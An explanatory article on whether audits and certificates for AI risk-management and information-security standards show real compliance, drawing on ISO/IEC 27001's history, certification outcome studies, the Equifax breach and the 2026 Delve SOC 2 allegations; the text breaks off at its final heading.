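# Auditing and certifying AI risk-management standards: do certificates show real compliance?

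## What it takes to audit or certify an AI risk framework

An AI risk-management framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should find, measure and limit the harm its AI systems might do. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written frameworks, some to support laws, some as voluntary standards and some as a company's own policies. An outsider usually cannot see whether anyone follows them. For example, a bank that buys a model for scoring loan applications may read that the developer checks its models for bias. The bank can take the developer's word or rely on someone who has examined whether the developer does those checks.

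Checking whether a framework meets its requirements is a form of conformity assessment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define this term in their joint vocabulary as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" (ISO/IEC, 2020). The definition covers products, processes, management systems, people and organisations. According to a note to the definition, the outcome can be negative, which is relevant when a scheme has hardly ever produced a negative outcome.

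In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They think more openness alone would not close the gap, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors with access to non-public information, but warn that such auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise".

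### One requirement, from text to certificate

Suppose a standard includes the requirement "The organisation shall test the system for unfair bias before release," and a company that sells a loan model wants to be certified against that standard.

The standards body acts first, and its choice of verbs determines what a company must do. ISO/IEC's 2021 drafting rules restrict committees to fixed verbal forms for requirements, recommendations and permissions. "Shall" makes a requirement, while "should", according to an older edition of the rules (ISO/IEC, 2004), marks a course of action as "preferred but not necessarily required". If a standard says a company "should" test for bias, the company could skip the test and an auditor would have no failure to record. KANBrief (2015), the newsletter of a German commission on workplace safety standards, cautions committees that a careless choice of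 verb leaves users of the standard unsure what binds them.

Even with "shall", the sentence is hard to audit. It doesn't specify which groups to compare, whether bias means a gap in approval rates or in how often the model turns down people who would have repaid, how big a gap is unfair, or whether a retrained version counts as a release. Two competent auditors could read the same file and disagree. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that a standard used for conformity assessment should be precise and contain requirements for objective verification. Its example is a standard for water pipes that sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and gives a test method, but lets manufacturers use any material that holds. The sentence about bias has no equivalent of that pressure figure.

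So somebody has to turn the sentence into criteria that an auditor can check for. For the loan model, these might be that every release has a test report dated before it, that the report compares error rates across groups the company named beforehand, and that any gap above a set limit goes to a particular manager who can stop the release. The committee may write this detail into the standard, or the owner of the certification scheme may add it. Often the company sets the limit itself, and then the auditor can only check whether the company kept to it.

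Next comes evidence. The company hands over test reports, release logs and minutes, and makes staff available for interview. The auditor works for a certification body, a firm or institute that sells audits and issues certificates, and will rarely read everything. Suppose the company released 40 versions in a year and the auditor picks eight at random. If four of the 40 went out untested, there is still a 39% chance that none of the four turns up in the sample. (If the company picks the eight, the figure means nothing.)

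If the sample contains an untested release, the auditor records a nonconformity and the company has to correct it. The audit team then makes a recommendation, the certification body decides, and the company gets its certificate. Tamura (2025), who writes from inside an audit firm, explains in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* that an AI management certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

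At the end of the chain, the bank reads the certificate and sees a company name, a standard and a scope, which is the part of the business that the audit covered. It probably does not see the eight releases or the limit on the gap. The certificate is also not a warranty. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project, reprints the ISO/IEC note that such a statement does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

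The bank's reason to trust the certification body is usually accreditation, in which a separate body examines whether the certifier is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC (2025) issued specific rules for certifiers of AI management systems in July of that year as ISO/IEC 42006. The rules cover conflicts of interest, auditors' competence, the time an audit must take, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, calls this "a new certification market". No higher body accredits the accreditation bodies themselves. According to Carnahan and Phelps, they declare their own compliance with the standard for accreditors, and peer assessment provides some further confidence.

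### Who vouches, and for what

Self-declaration is a less rigorous option. A supplier tests its own product, or pays someone to, and then states on its own authority that the product conforms. In certification, an independent body makes that statement. Carnahan and Phelps say that self-declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little damage, where there are suitable penalties for bad products, or where bad products can be taken off the market. The last condition is hard to meet for an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

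"Attestation" causes more confusion because it has two meanings. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it is a general term that includes self-declaration, certification and accreditation. Software buyers mostly see it used more narrowly, for an accountant's signed opinion on whether a company's description of its controls is fair and the controls are suitable. A control is a specific measure against a risk, such as the bias test. Because the accountant starts from the company's own description, a reader needs both the description and the opinion.

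It also matters exactly what the auditor examined. A product test of the loan model would run applications through it and measure the gap between groups. A management-system audit would check who decides to run a test, who reads the result, and what happens when the result is bad. An auditor who reads a bias report has not measured any bias. A careless company might have a fair model by luck, while a company with an orderly process could find a gap, accept it at the proper level of seniority, record the reasons, and keep its certificate while selling a biased model.

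Testing products doesn't remove the need to audit management, because a product test describes one version on one day. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so an accurate audit finding can mislead within days or weeks. They propose that findings should lapse automatically once their key assumptions stop holding. A company with a working risk-management process would at least rerun the test when the model changed. An auditor would still need evidence that the process works, and certifying the process doesn't establish the state of the current model.

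### Three questions for any scheme

A framework must first be auditable, meaning that an organisation can fail it and that its text is precise enough for two competent auditors with the same evidence to reach the same verdict. Guidance is not auditable because it sets no requirements. A requirement such as "shall test for unfair bias" is too vague to audit consistently.

Auditors also assess conformity, which means checking whether the evidence shows what the organisation does or only what it has written. A bias policy is weak evidence of what it does. A release log showing that a bad result delayed a launch by three weeks is much better, because few companies would stage such a delay.

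A practice is effective if it reduces harm. The loan company might test every release, as the standard requires, but use data that doesn't resemble its applicants. It would then conform to the standard without making applicants any better off. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but ignores the heating element. A pot could meet that standard and still be unsafe.

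These properties can conflict. The easiest way to make the bias requirement auditable would be to demand a signed report of at least ten pages before each release. Any two auditors would agree on whether the report exists, but the demand would do almost nothing for borrowers. A standard can also have legal consequences before anyone has evidence that it works. For example, EU law presumes that a company that follows certain standards complies with the law those standards support.

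### What a reader can infer from a pass

How much a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence depends on how many applicants comply and how often the audit passes compliers and non-compliers. Suppose 1,000 companies apply and 700 of them comply. A lax audit passes 95% of the compliers (665 companies) and 60% of the non-compliers (180 companies). Of the 845 certified companies, about 79% would comply, compared with 70% of all applicants.

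| Share of non-compliers that the audit passes | Certificates per 1,000 applicants | Holders that comply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 695 | 96% |
| 60% | 845 | 79% |
| 100% (with every complier passing too) | 1,000 | 70% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to any audit. A pass multiplies the odds that a company complies by the pass rate for compliant companies divided by the pass rate for non-compliant ones. In the lax audit this ratio is 95 to 60, or about 1.6; in the strict one it is 9.5. Nearly all of the certificate's value comes from failing non-compliant companies, because passing more compliant ones makes little difference. Even if the lax audit passed all 700 compliant companies, the share of certified companies that comply would rise only to just under 80%.

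*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) applies the same reasoning to real seals. A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. To measure how sites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. The software also installed downloadable programs on virtual computers to look for spyware. In a sample of more than 500,000 leading sites, described in Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. On this evidence, the seal was a mild sign that a site was untrustworthy. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had limited positive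 value, so the problem is not inherent to seals.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Neither figure refutes Edelman. The lax audit in the calculation above rejects 15.5% of applicants, a higher share than TRUSTe's, and is still not worth much. And if the companies most in need of a seal are the most eager to apply, the certified group can be worse than the uncertified one even when the audit sorts applicants fairly well.

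The comparison has weaknesses, though. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. More importantly, SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules. After a tester gave an email address to one certified site, Maxmoolah.com, the address received 485 emails a week, but the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses with third parties. Such a site might comply with a rule requiring it to follow its stated policy. The data show that the seal was a poor guide to whether a site treated users decently, but not how much of the problem came from lax auditing and how much from weak rules.

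### Box-ticking, and the case for imperfect audits

Box-ticking means producing the evidence an audit requires without following the practice that evidence is meant to show. At the loan company, an engineer runs a default script before each release, and its report goes into a folder that nobody opens until the auditor comes.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gives the best-known account of why this happens. Starting in the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and environmental policy. Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* traces this growth to political demands for accountability and argues that those demands exceeded what audits can do. Audits are rituals in the sense that performing them gives comfort, whatever they uncover. Professional work is hard for an outsider to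 judge, so auditors instead examine the organisation's system for controlling the work, which at least leaves documents, and the organisation learns to produce them.

In The Independent in 1994, Power objected to a narrow idea of audit that pushed out other kinds of accountability, but he granted that business and the public sector tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. He never concluded that audits should be abolished, and in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) he went further, allowing that auditing may add value.

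The practical argument for imperfect audits is that they make organisations write things down and assign responsibilities. To pass even a lax audit, the loan company has to choose a limit for the gap, name the manager who can stop a release, and keep a log. If borrowers later complain, an investigator can start with a name and a date. TRUSTe's claim that every site it certified had to change something is some evidence for this, but TRUSTe was selling the certification and didn't say how much the changes mattered.

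Both views fit into the earlier calculation. If preparing for the lax audit raises the share of applicants that comply from 70% to 85%, a certificate holder has a 90% probability of complying, even though the auditors are no better at detecting non-compliance. If companies improve only their paperwork, compliance stays at 70%. If the audit then passes 90% of non-compliers, the probability that a certificate holder complies falls to 71%, one point above the rate among all applicants.

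## ISO/IEC 27001: how a security code of practice became a certificate

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, follows the model of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing the security of information, both on paper and on computers. *The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard* (Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research, ranks ISO/IEC 27001 as the third most widespread ISO certification, after those for quality and the environment. Organisations have held certificates to it, or to its British predecessor, since the late 1990s, which is long enough to ask whether preparing for an audit changes what organisations do or only their paperwork.

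### From advice to requirements

In 1993 Britain's Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), worried about a growing number of security breaches, worked with the British Standards Institution (BSI) and seven large companies to write a code of practice, a catalogue of sensible safeguards. BSI's *Information Security* (2002) lists the companies, among them Shell, Unilever, Marks and Spencer and Midland Bank. BSI published the code in February 1995 as BS 7799.

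Nobody could fail the code of practice, because it consisted of guidance. Assessors also had no way of knowing which safeguards to look for, since a company might have good reasons to skip some in the catalogue and use others that were not in it. There was still demand for certificates. The Dutch adopted the British text and had a certification scheme running by early 1997, with an advanced level that allowed for safeguards from outside the catalogue.

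In February 1998, BSI responded by publishing a second part that set requirements for managing security but left the choice of safeguards open. An organisation had to assess its risks, choose safeguards to match, record its choices and the reasons for them, and check that the safeguards worked. An assessor could then compare what the organisation did with what it had written down.

This made the standard auditable, but it also means the organisation itself sets much of what the auditor checks, as with the loan company's limit on bias. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate and have very different security. Every later edition has kept this arrangement.

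### The stricter certificate that nobody bought

The first British certification scheme, c:cure, was meant to be more demanding than usual. Normally an accreditation body approves a certification firm, and the firm decides which of its staff to send. Under c:cure, every auditor had to pass a personal assessment. In *Resistance and power in a security certification scheme*, Silva, Hsu and colleagues (2016) reconstruct the scheme's later history from documents and 14 interviews with people who had designed, run or dealt with it.

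The DTI put £1 million into the scheme, and a minister launched it in April 1998. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the government had planned to make certification compulsory but decided against it. A former DTI official remembered a target of 20 to 30 certificates in the first year and 60 in the second. By July 2000 there were ten, and the steering committee closed the scheme that October.

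Part of the trouble was a shortage of auditors. In November 1999 only 11 people had qualified, four of them provisionally. One candidate, whose contract forbade naming clients, recalled an interview that "descended to farce" because an assessor from quality management could not understand why the application named none. Meanwhile a company could buy an ordinary certificate against the same standard for less, and certification bodies abroad recognised it. BSI sold these certificates too, although one of its own units managed c:cure. The head of security policy at the DTI gave up on the scheme after learning that the national accreditation body could not stop certifiers from issuing the cheaper version.

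Silva and colleagues conclude that a more rigorous scheme will probably lose to a cheaper one unless someone with power makes it compulsory. The case supports this only in part, because c:cure had other handicaps. It was a purely British scheme for a standard that the government was trying to spread abroad, and few organisations in Britain wanted a certificate of either kind. In a 1998 survey of 1,000 organisations, a quarter had heard of BS 7799 and 5% planned to seek certification. Five years later UK companies still held only 80 certificates, according to a 2003 news story circulated on the Information Security News mailing list. A DTI official called the number "appalling", but admitted that the department itself was unlikely to pay for certification until it was forced to.

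Some organisations that stayed away from certification had a better alternative. A security chief at a bank told Silva and colleagues that the bank's contracts obliged its partners to match BS 7799 and let the bank audit them, so it had no reason to ask for certificates. Certificates matter most to customers that cannot inspect their suppliers themselves, and these customers are also the least able to tell a careful auditor from a careless one.

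### The international editions

ISO's members narrowly voted down the code of practice in 1996 and accepted a revised text in 2000, as ISO/IEC 17799. The code is now ISO/IEC 27002 and is still guidance. Part 2, which contains the requirements, became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005.

The 2005 edition had an annex of 133 controls, and researchers complained that some made little sense for organisations with little technology, or led to rigid procedures. Culot and colleagues note that the annex stopped being mandatory in the 2013 edition. Since then, organisations have chosen controls based on their own risks and used the annex to check for omissions. The 2022 edition reorganised the annex's 114 controls into 93, including new ones for concerns such as cloud services. The main text, which every certified organisation must meet in full, still sets out the management cycle of Part 2.

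### How an audit runs

The loan-model company from the previous section might want a certificate because the banks that send it applicants' records have started to ask for one. American customers often ask instead for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's attestation. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026), in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, put the usual preparation time at six to 18 months and cite an earlier estimate of a cost of more than €50,000.

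The company first chooses the scope itself, down to particular sites, teams, systems and services. In doing so, it must consider what the covered part exchanges with everything outside it.

The company then assesses its risks. It lists what could happen to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, and rates each risk by a method of its own choosing. Suppose it scores likelihood and damage from one to five and multiplies them. A stolen laptop full of applicants' files gets three for likelihood and four for damage, which makes 12. If the company has decided to act on anything above ten, it must act on this risk, and encrypting the laptops might cut the damage to one and the score to three. If it has decided to act only above 15, it may leave the laptops alone, provided that the manager who owns the risk accepts it. An auditor can challenge a score that makes no sense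 or a method that gives a different answer each time, but can't fail the company just for accepting more risk than the auditor would.

Some of the researchers whom Culot and colleagues reviewed praise this freedom, while others report that the lack of method leads to inaccurate risk analysis and leaves too much to the judgment of whoever is in charge.

The results go into the Statement of Applicability. For each control in the annex, the company records whether it uses the control, why, and whether the control is in place yet, and it adds any controls of its own. A company that writes no software might leave out the controls on secure programming. The statement solves the assessor's old problem with the code of practice, because it lists the safeguards the auditor should look for. It also lets the company shrink the audit, because nobody will test a control that the company has left out for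 a plausible reason.

The certification body then audits in two stages. Stage 1 is mostly a document review. The auditor reads the scope, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability and the company's internal audit records, and judges whether the company is ready. At stage 2 the auditor goes on site (or, increasingly, on a video call) to see whether practice matches the documents. The auditor might pick ten laptops and check that they are encrypted, or check whether the logins of ten people who left last year still work.

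When a company's practice differs from a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity and grades it as major or minor. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, as when a company has not redone its risk assessment since moving everything to the cloud. If one of ten leavers still had a working login, that would normally be minor, though several minor failures of the same kind can add up to a major one. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers of management systems, the certifier must verify that the company has dealt with a major nonconformity before issuing the certificate. For a minor one, it only has to accept the company's plan for dealing with it, so a company can be certified while the leaver's login still works.

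A certificate lasts three years. Yearly surveillance audits cover only part of the system, and a fuller recertification audit takes place before the certificate expires. ISO's annual survey counts valid certificates but not refusals, so outsiders cannot use it to work out how often applicants fail.

### A true certificate that misleads

Suppose the loan-model company has 200 employees, and the scope on its certificate is "operation of the scoring service, Leeds office". Twelve people in Leeds run the servers. They install updates on time, keep the server room locked and close employees' accounts on the day they leave. The auditor finds nothing wrong.

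The company also copies applicants' records to a team in Manchester, which uses them to retrain the model. That team keeps the copies in a shared online folder with a single password. Somebody outside the company gets the password and steals the same records that the Leeds team had guarded well. Nothing on the certificate was false. A good auditor would have asked about the transfer to Manchester, because it crosses the boundary of the certificate's scope, but the company could have satisfied the auditor with a written agreement between the two offices, and nobody would have opened the folder.

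A bank could have spotted the problem by comparing the certificate's scope with the route its data takes. It could also have requested the Statement of Applicability, which the certificate cites by version but does not reproduce. A purchasing department that screens 300 suppliers using a form with the question "ISO 27001 certified? Yes/No" will not make either check.

Narrow scopes are not rare. *Business Impacts of International Standards for Information Security Management* covers six companies in Britain and the Netherlands, of which two had certified the whole company and four only particular departments. Six companies are too few to estimate how common this is, and there can be good reasons for it. A firm may start with the department that handles the most sensitive data and extend the scope later, but outsiders cannot tell whether a narrow scope is a first step or an evasion.

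### Are certified organisations more secure?

There seems to be no good study of whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches than similar organisations without a certificate, which is what a buyer most wants to know. Culot and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2020 and kept 96 works. About a quarter of the studies mentioned any outcome of certification, and only half of those had evidence for it, mostly from case studies and expert opinion. Just three works focused on the effects of certification, of which two measured share prices and the third had no data.

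Researchers often use share prices because they are public. An event study compares a company's share price in the days around an announcement with the price predicted from the rest of the market. Özmen and colleagues summarise several such studies of ISO/IEC 27001. Tejay and Shoraka (2011) found no significant effect for 32 US companies. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016) compared 25 certified firms in Europe and the United States with uncertified firms in the same sectors and also found no sign of a benefit. They concluded that the certificate served more to satisfy regulators than to give firms an advantage.

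Larger samples have produced effects in both directions. Deane and colleagues (2019) studied 111 announcements in the United States and found that shares rose by 0.72% more than expected over the day of the news and the day before. In *The stock market impact of information security investments*, Malliouris and Simpson (2019) examined 76 certifications in two dozen countries, nearly all from 2015 to 2018, and found a significant fall. They had not expected this, particularly because 145 awards under Cyber Essentials, a more basic British scheme, were associated with a rise. One possibility they raise is that investors take a new certificate as a hint that the company has hidden a breach.

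Even if these results agreed, they would not show whether certification improves security. A share price reflects what investors believe about a company's future profits, and investors cannot see how well it protects its laptops any better than the bank can. The same objection applies to Podrecca and colleagues (2022), who found higher profitability and labour productivity among certified firms in a sample of 143 listed in the United States. Certification could have that effect by attracting new customers, even if it prevented no thefts.

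The newest work does use data on breaches, but to study share prices. Garg and colleagues (2025), also summarised by Özmen and colleagues, compared the risk of a share-price crash at US-listed firms that had suffered breaches with the risk at firms that had not. They found that certification does not entirely prevent such crashes but may soften the market's reaction to a breach. They did not measure how often certified firms were breached.

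A proper study would be hard to do. Breaches are fairly rare, so it would need many firms. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of uncertified firms have a serious breach in a year and certification cuts this to 4%. A simple comparison would need about 6,700 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Certified firms can also look worse than they are, both because firms often invest in security after an attack and because firms with better monitoring discover breaches that others miss.

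Economists used survey data from Israeli firms and a government cybersecurity directive to separate the effect of security controls from the tendency to buy them after an attack. Firms that adopted more controls were less likely to suffer a breach. This is indirect evidence for ISO/IEC 27001, because a company that prepares honestly for the audit will usually end up with more controls than it had. The evidence does not apply to a company that only writes the controls down. Culot and colleagues found few studies of how common that is, though one described adoption as sometimes "cosmetic and not substantial", and another reported that some companies "put in as little effort as possible".

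### Evidence from factories

Environmental management offers better data, because regulators in many countries record what factories emit and whom they fine. ISO 14001, the environmental standard, works the same way as ISO/IEC 27001. A plant must set objectives, assess its effects on the environment, and check and correct itself, but the standard sets no emission limits.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) measured how far plants certified to ISO 14001 followed the standard in daily practice, and compared their environmental performance with that of uncertified plants. As a group, the certified plants performed no better. Plants that had implemented the standard well did outperform the uncertified ones, but poor implementers were indistinguishable from them. Nobody seems to have done a similar study for security.

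So the practices may well work, but a buyer can learn little from the certificate, because good and poor implementers both hold it. In terms of the earlier calculation, the audit passes too many non-compliers. However, a well-run plant may both take its management system seriously and pollute less for other reasons, and a comparison of this kind cannot fully separate the effect of the practices from those reasons.

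Similarly, in data from more than 80,000 Mexican facilities, plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to get certified, and afterwards regulators fined them just as often as similar plants without a certificate. By contrast, Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi followed 583 listed companies in 46 countries from 2009 to 2018 and found that adopting ISO 14001 reduced the carbon they emitted relative to their size. Both findings can be right. Investors and journalists watch large listed companies, and cutting carbon often lowers fuel bills, whereas a plant that has just paid a fine may want a certificate mainly to repair its reputation.

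Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how thoroughly to comply, depending partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected. This conflicts with the usual purpose of a certificate, which is to spare customers the trouble of monitoring.

### What the standard promises

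Defenders of ISO/IEC 27001 reply that it never promised to prevent every breach. The standard sets requirements for "establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving" a management system. *Forecasting the diffusion of ISO/IEC 27001* points out that it requires no specific security technology and follows a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting on the results. It includes controls for dealing with incidents, which are expected to happen, so a certified company that suffers a breach, finds the cause and fixes it has done what the standard requires.

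That is a fair answer to anyone who cites a single breach as proof that certification is worthless, but a weaker answer to the missing evidence. If the process leads to improvement, breaches across thousands of organisations should become rarer, smaller or quicker to detect, and somebody should be able to measure the change. Certificate holders also make claims that go beyond the standard. Özmen and colleagues examined 97 technology firms in Finland, 35 of them certified, and found that the firms' reports and press releases linked certification with resilience to cyberattacks as well as with continuous improvement.

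The breach at Equifax, an American credit reference agency, is a harder case for the defenders because it involved a failure of process. In March 2017 the company learned of a flaw in the software Apache Struts and ordered its staff to install the fix within 48 hours, but this did not happen. Intruders got in through the flaw in May, and the company noticed them on 29 July. BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*, a trade association's summary of a MarketWatch story, states that a subsidiary of Ernst & Young had audited and certified Equifax's processes for updating software, fixing bugs and detecting hacks. These same processes failed in the breach. Without the audit file, it is impossible to know whether the auditor missed a standing weakness or saw a sound procedure that people later ignored.

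Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, fined Equifax's UK subsidiary £11.2 million. Its *Final Notice* (2023) puts the number of people affected at about 148 million in the United States and 13.8 million in Britain. The regulator called the attack "entirely preventable" and found that the subsidiary had known beforehand about serious problems with software updates at its American parent, but had done nothing. According to *The Equifax cyber fine*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, the executive in charge of the subsidiary's security had relied on an auditor's ISO certification of the parent's systems.

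## SOC 2: the Delve allegations and the problem of auditors paid by the audited

American customers often want a SOC 2 report instead of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It is one of the System and Organization Controls reports, which accountants have issued since 2011 under the standards of their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In 2026, anonymous former customers of Delve, a San Francisco start-up that helps companies obtain these reports, accused it of writing the auditors' findings itself. Delve denies this, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it. The accusers also published several hundred of the reports, which suppliers normally show only to their own customers.

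### What a SOC 2 report contains

A SOC 2 report is an attestation in the accounting sense, signed by a certified public accountant (CPA). In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, stresses that it is not a certification. She compares its assurance to that of a financial audit, and objects to "SOC certification" badges because they suggest that every holder has done the same things.

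The accountant judges the controls against the trust services criteria, which cover five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company decides which to include, and most include at least security. For the loan-model company, security would cover closing the logins of people who leave. Processing integrity would cover whether an applicant's income reaches the model unaltered, but not whether the resulting score is fair. If the company included only security, it could still tell the banks that it had a SOC 2 report.

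The criteria are broad, and a company need not address every "point of focus" that the AICPA lists under each one. *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a summary by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, explains that the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria. As with ISO/IEC 27001, the company therefore decides much of what it is audited against.

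SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a Type I report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date, such as 31 March. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, such as April to September. The loan-model company could write a rule about closing logins on 30 March and get a clean Type I report the next day. To get a clean Type II report for April to September, it would have to follow that rule for all six months.

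Suppose 40 people left in those six months and the company had promised to close each person's login within a day. The accountant might pick ten of them and compare their personnel records with the system's logs. If one login stayed open for three weeks, the accountant records an exception. Enough serious exceptions lead to a qualified opinion, which means the controls were adequate apart from a stated failing. One login closed late would probably not lead to a qualified opinion, but the bank would still see the exception in the report.

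A finished SOC 2 report begins with the accountant's opinion, followed by a signed statement from the company's management, a description of the system, and a list of controls with the accountant's tests and results. The company supplies the description, and the accountant must write the opinion, tests and results. The case against Delve depends on who wrote those three parts.

### Who checks the accountant

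Most American states allow only licensed CPA firms to perform SOC 2 examinations. The AICPA's code also requires the accountant to be independent of the company under examination. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) applies the code to auditors' dealings with SOC 2 software vendors. An auditor's independence may be at risk if most of its clients come from one vendor, if the vendor sets the deadline, or if the vendor sells the examination as part of a package and fixes the fee. The code does allow accountants to be paid by the company they audit, as they normally are.

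The profession also inspects itself through peer review. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), enrolled firms must have other accountants examine their work once every three years. The firm normally picks and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as the auditor. Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, a blog post by a software vendor, points out that a new firm can also sell reports for some time before its first review.

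### What the leaked reports contain

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that collects a customer's evidence and prepares it for an auditor. It told customers that AI could cut the work from months to days. It raised $32 million in July 2025 and claims more than 1,700 customers, several of them AI start-ups.

In December 2025 an anonymous email told hundreds of those customers that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public. A group of customers compared notes, and in March 2026 one of them published the results on Substack under a pseudonym. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the company of supplying fake evidence and writing conclusions that the auditors merely signed.

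The charge of fake evidence rests mostly on the customers' own experience and screenshots. DeepDelver says a customer could click "accept" to adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings, ten default risks as a risk assessment, and three invented security incidents as a drill. It also alleges that Delve marked background checks, training and laptop security as complete for employees who had done none of them. Marking a background check as complete when nobody did it has no innocent use, whereas template minutes can be harmless if a board then meets and someone corrects the text.

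DeepDelver is not a neutral witness. In the post, DeepDelver admits that their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. The company then kept quiet when Delve's software gave customers false answers about the company's security.

There is documentary evidence for the charge about the auditors' conclusions. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, of which 259 were Type II. The same sentence about software that scans employees' devices appears in 493 of the 494, a figure that is easy to misread as a count of identical reports. Another sentence, which contains a grammatical mistake, appears in 492. Both come from the description of the system, where some shared wording is to be expected because many small companies protect their laptops in much the same way.

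The test results are harder to explain. In all 259 Type II reports, DeepDelver found the same four controls marked as impossible to test, for the same reasons:

| What the company had promised | Result in all 259 reports |
|---|---|
| To record security incidents and learn from them | Not testable, because no incident occurred |
| To announce significant changes among key staff | Not testable, because there were none |
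| To delete a customer's data when the customer leaves | Not testable, because no customer left |
| To hold insurance against cyberattacks | Not testable, because no cyber incident occurred |

Any one of these results is plausible for a small company over three months. But if each company independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers in that time, the chance that all 259 lost none would be less than one in 500,000. At 99% each, it would be only about 7%. The insurance result makes no sense even for a single company, because an auditor can test that control by asking to see the policy, whether or not there has been an attack.

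Some drafts already contained the auditor's opinion and test results even though the customer had not yet supplied a description of the company, a network diagram or a signature, so the results could not have come from testing that customer's systems. Other leaked files look like trials of the software, including an independent auditor's report on a company whose name had been entered as "g". Another draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number under the opinion.

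All of these were drafts, and an auditor could have replaced the text before signing. DeepDelver therefore compared drafts with final reports that customers had published. For the company Ziina, the only difference was a digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of Cluely, an AI start-up, and the other companies in the spreadsheet. This comparison is the most important step in the argument, and anyone with a few of the final reports could repeat it.

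One customer, Duos Edge, had replaced the standard description with a detailed account of its own system. But it kept the standard list of controls and test results, which had little to do with that system. The company also stated that the examination had covered all five subjects, although the only tests in the report concerned security. A customer who read the whole report could have noticed that discrepancy without any leak.

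None of this shows that Delve's customers had poor security, and Duos Edge may have been very well protected. If DeepDelver is right, the reports contained no information about customers' security, because the results would have been the same whatever the companies did.

### Delve's answer

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejects the charges one by one. The company says it does not conduct audits or issue reports. It says its software gathers information, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for the customer to edit. According to Delve, licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report and opinion.

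Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network, which Delve describes as independent, accredited firms that other compliance platforms also use. Delve says similar wording is normal because most platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards. It says it uses auditors' templates but does not prescribe the final reports. It also says the minutes, policies and forms are "starting points only", which customers must review and correct. Delve disputes that its product is mostly manual, citing more than 120 automated integrations where DeepDelver had credited it with 14, and attributes the attack to competition in the industry.

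In a later, more contrite statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik and his co-founder Selin Kocalar apologised to customers and conceded that Delve had grown too fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve said it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting all automation that touched audit workflows, and offering customers free re-audits and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. It also promised that customers and auditors would talk directly from then on.

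In the same statement, Kaushik attributes the affair to a cyberattack. He says someone bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied internal data and used it for a smear campaign built on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. In December, he had told customers that human error had made the document public, according to an email that DeepDelver reproduces. Both accounts could be true, since an attacker can copy a file that somebody left open. Either way, Delve acknowledges that the spreadsheet came from its own systems and has not called the leaked reports forgeries.

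Delve's point about templates is a good explanation for the 493 files and may also explain the identical lists of controls. It does not explain why 259 companies had the same test results, because a result should depend on what the auditor found. Perhaps the auditors supplied a template with the results already filled in. That would shift the blame from Delve to the auditors, but the report would be no more reliable for the bank reading it. Delve could also be right that auditors did real tests but lazily left the standard wording in place. The auditors' working papers would settle the question, because they should record whom the auditors sampled and when, but nobody has published them.

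### What followed

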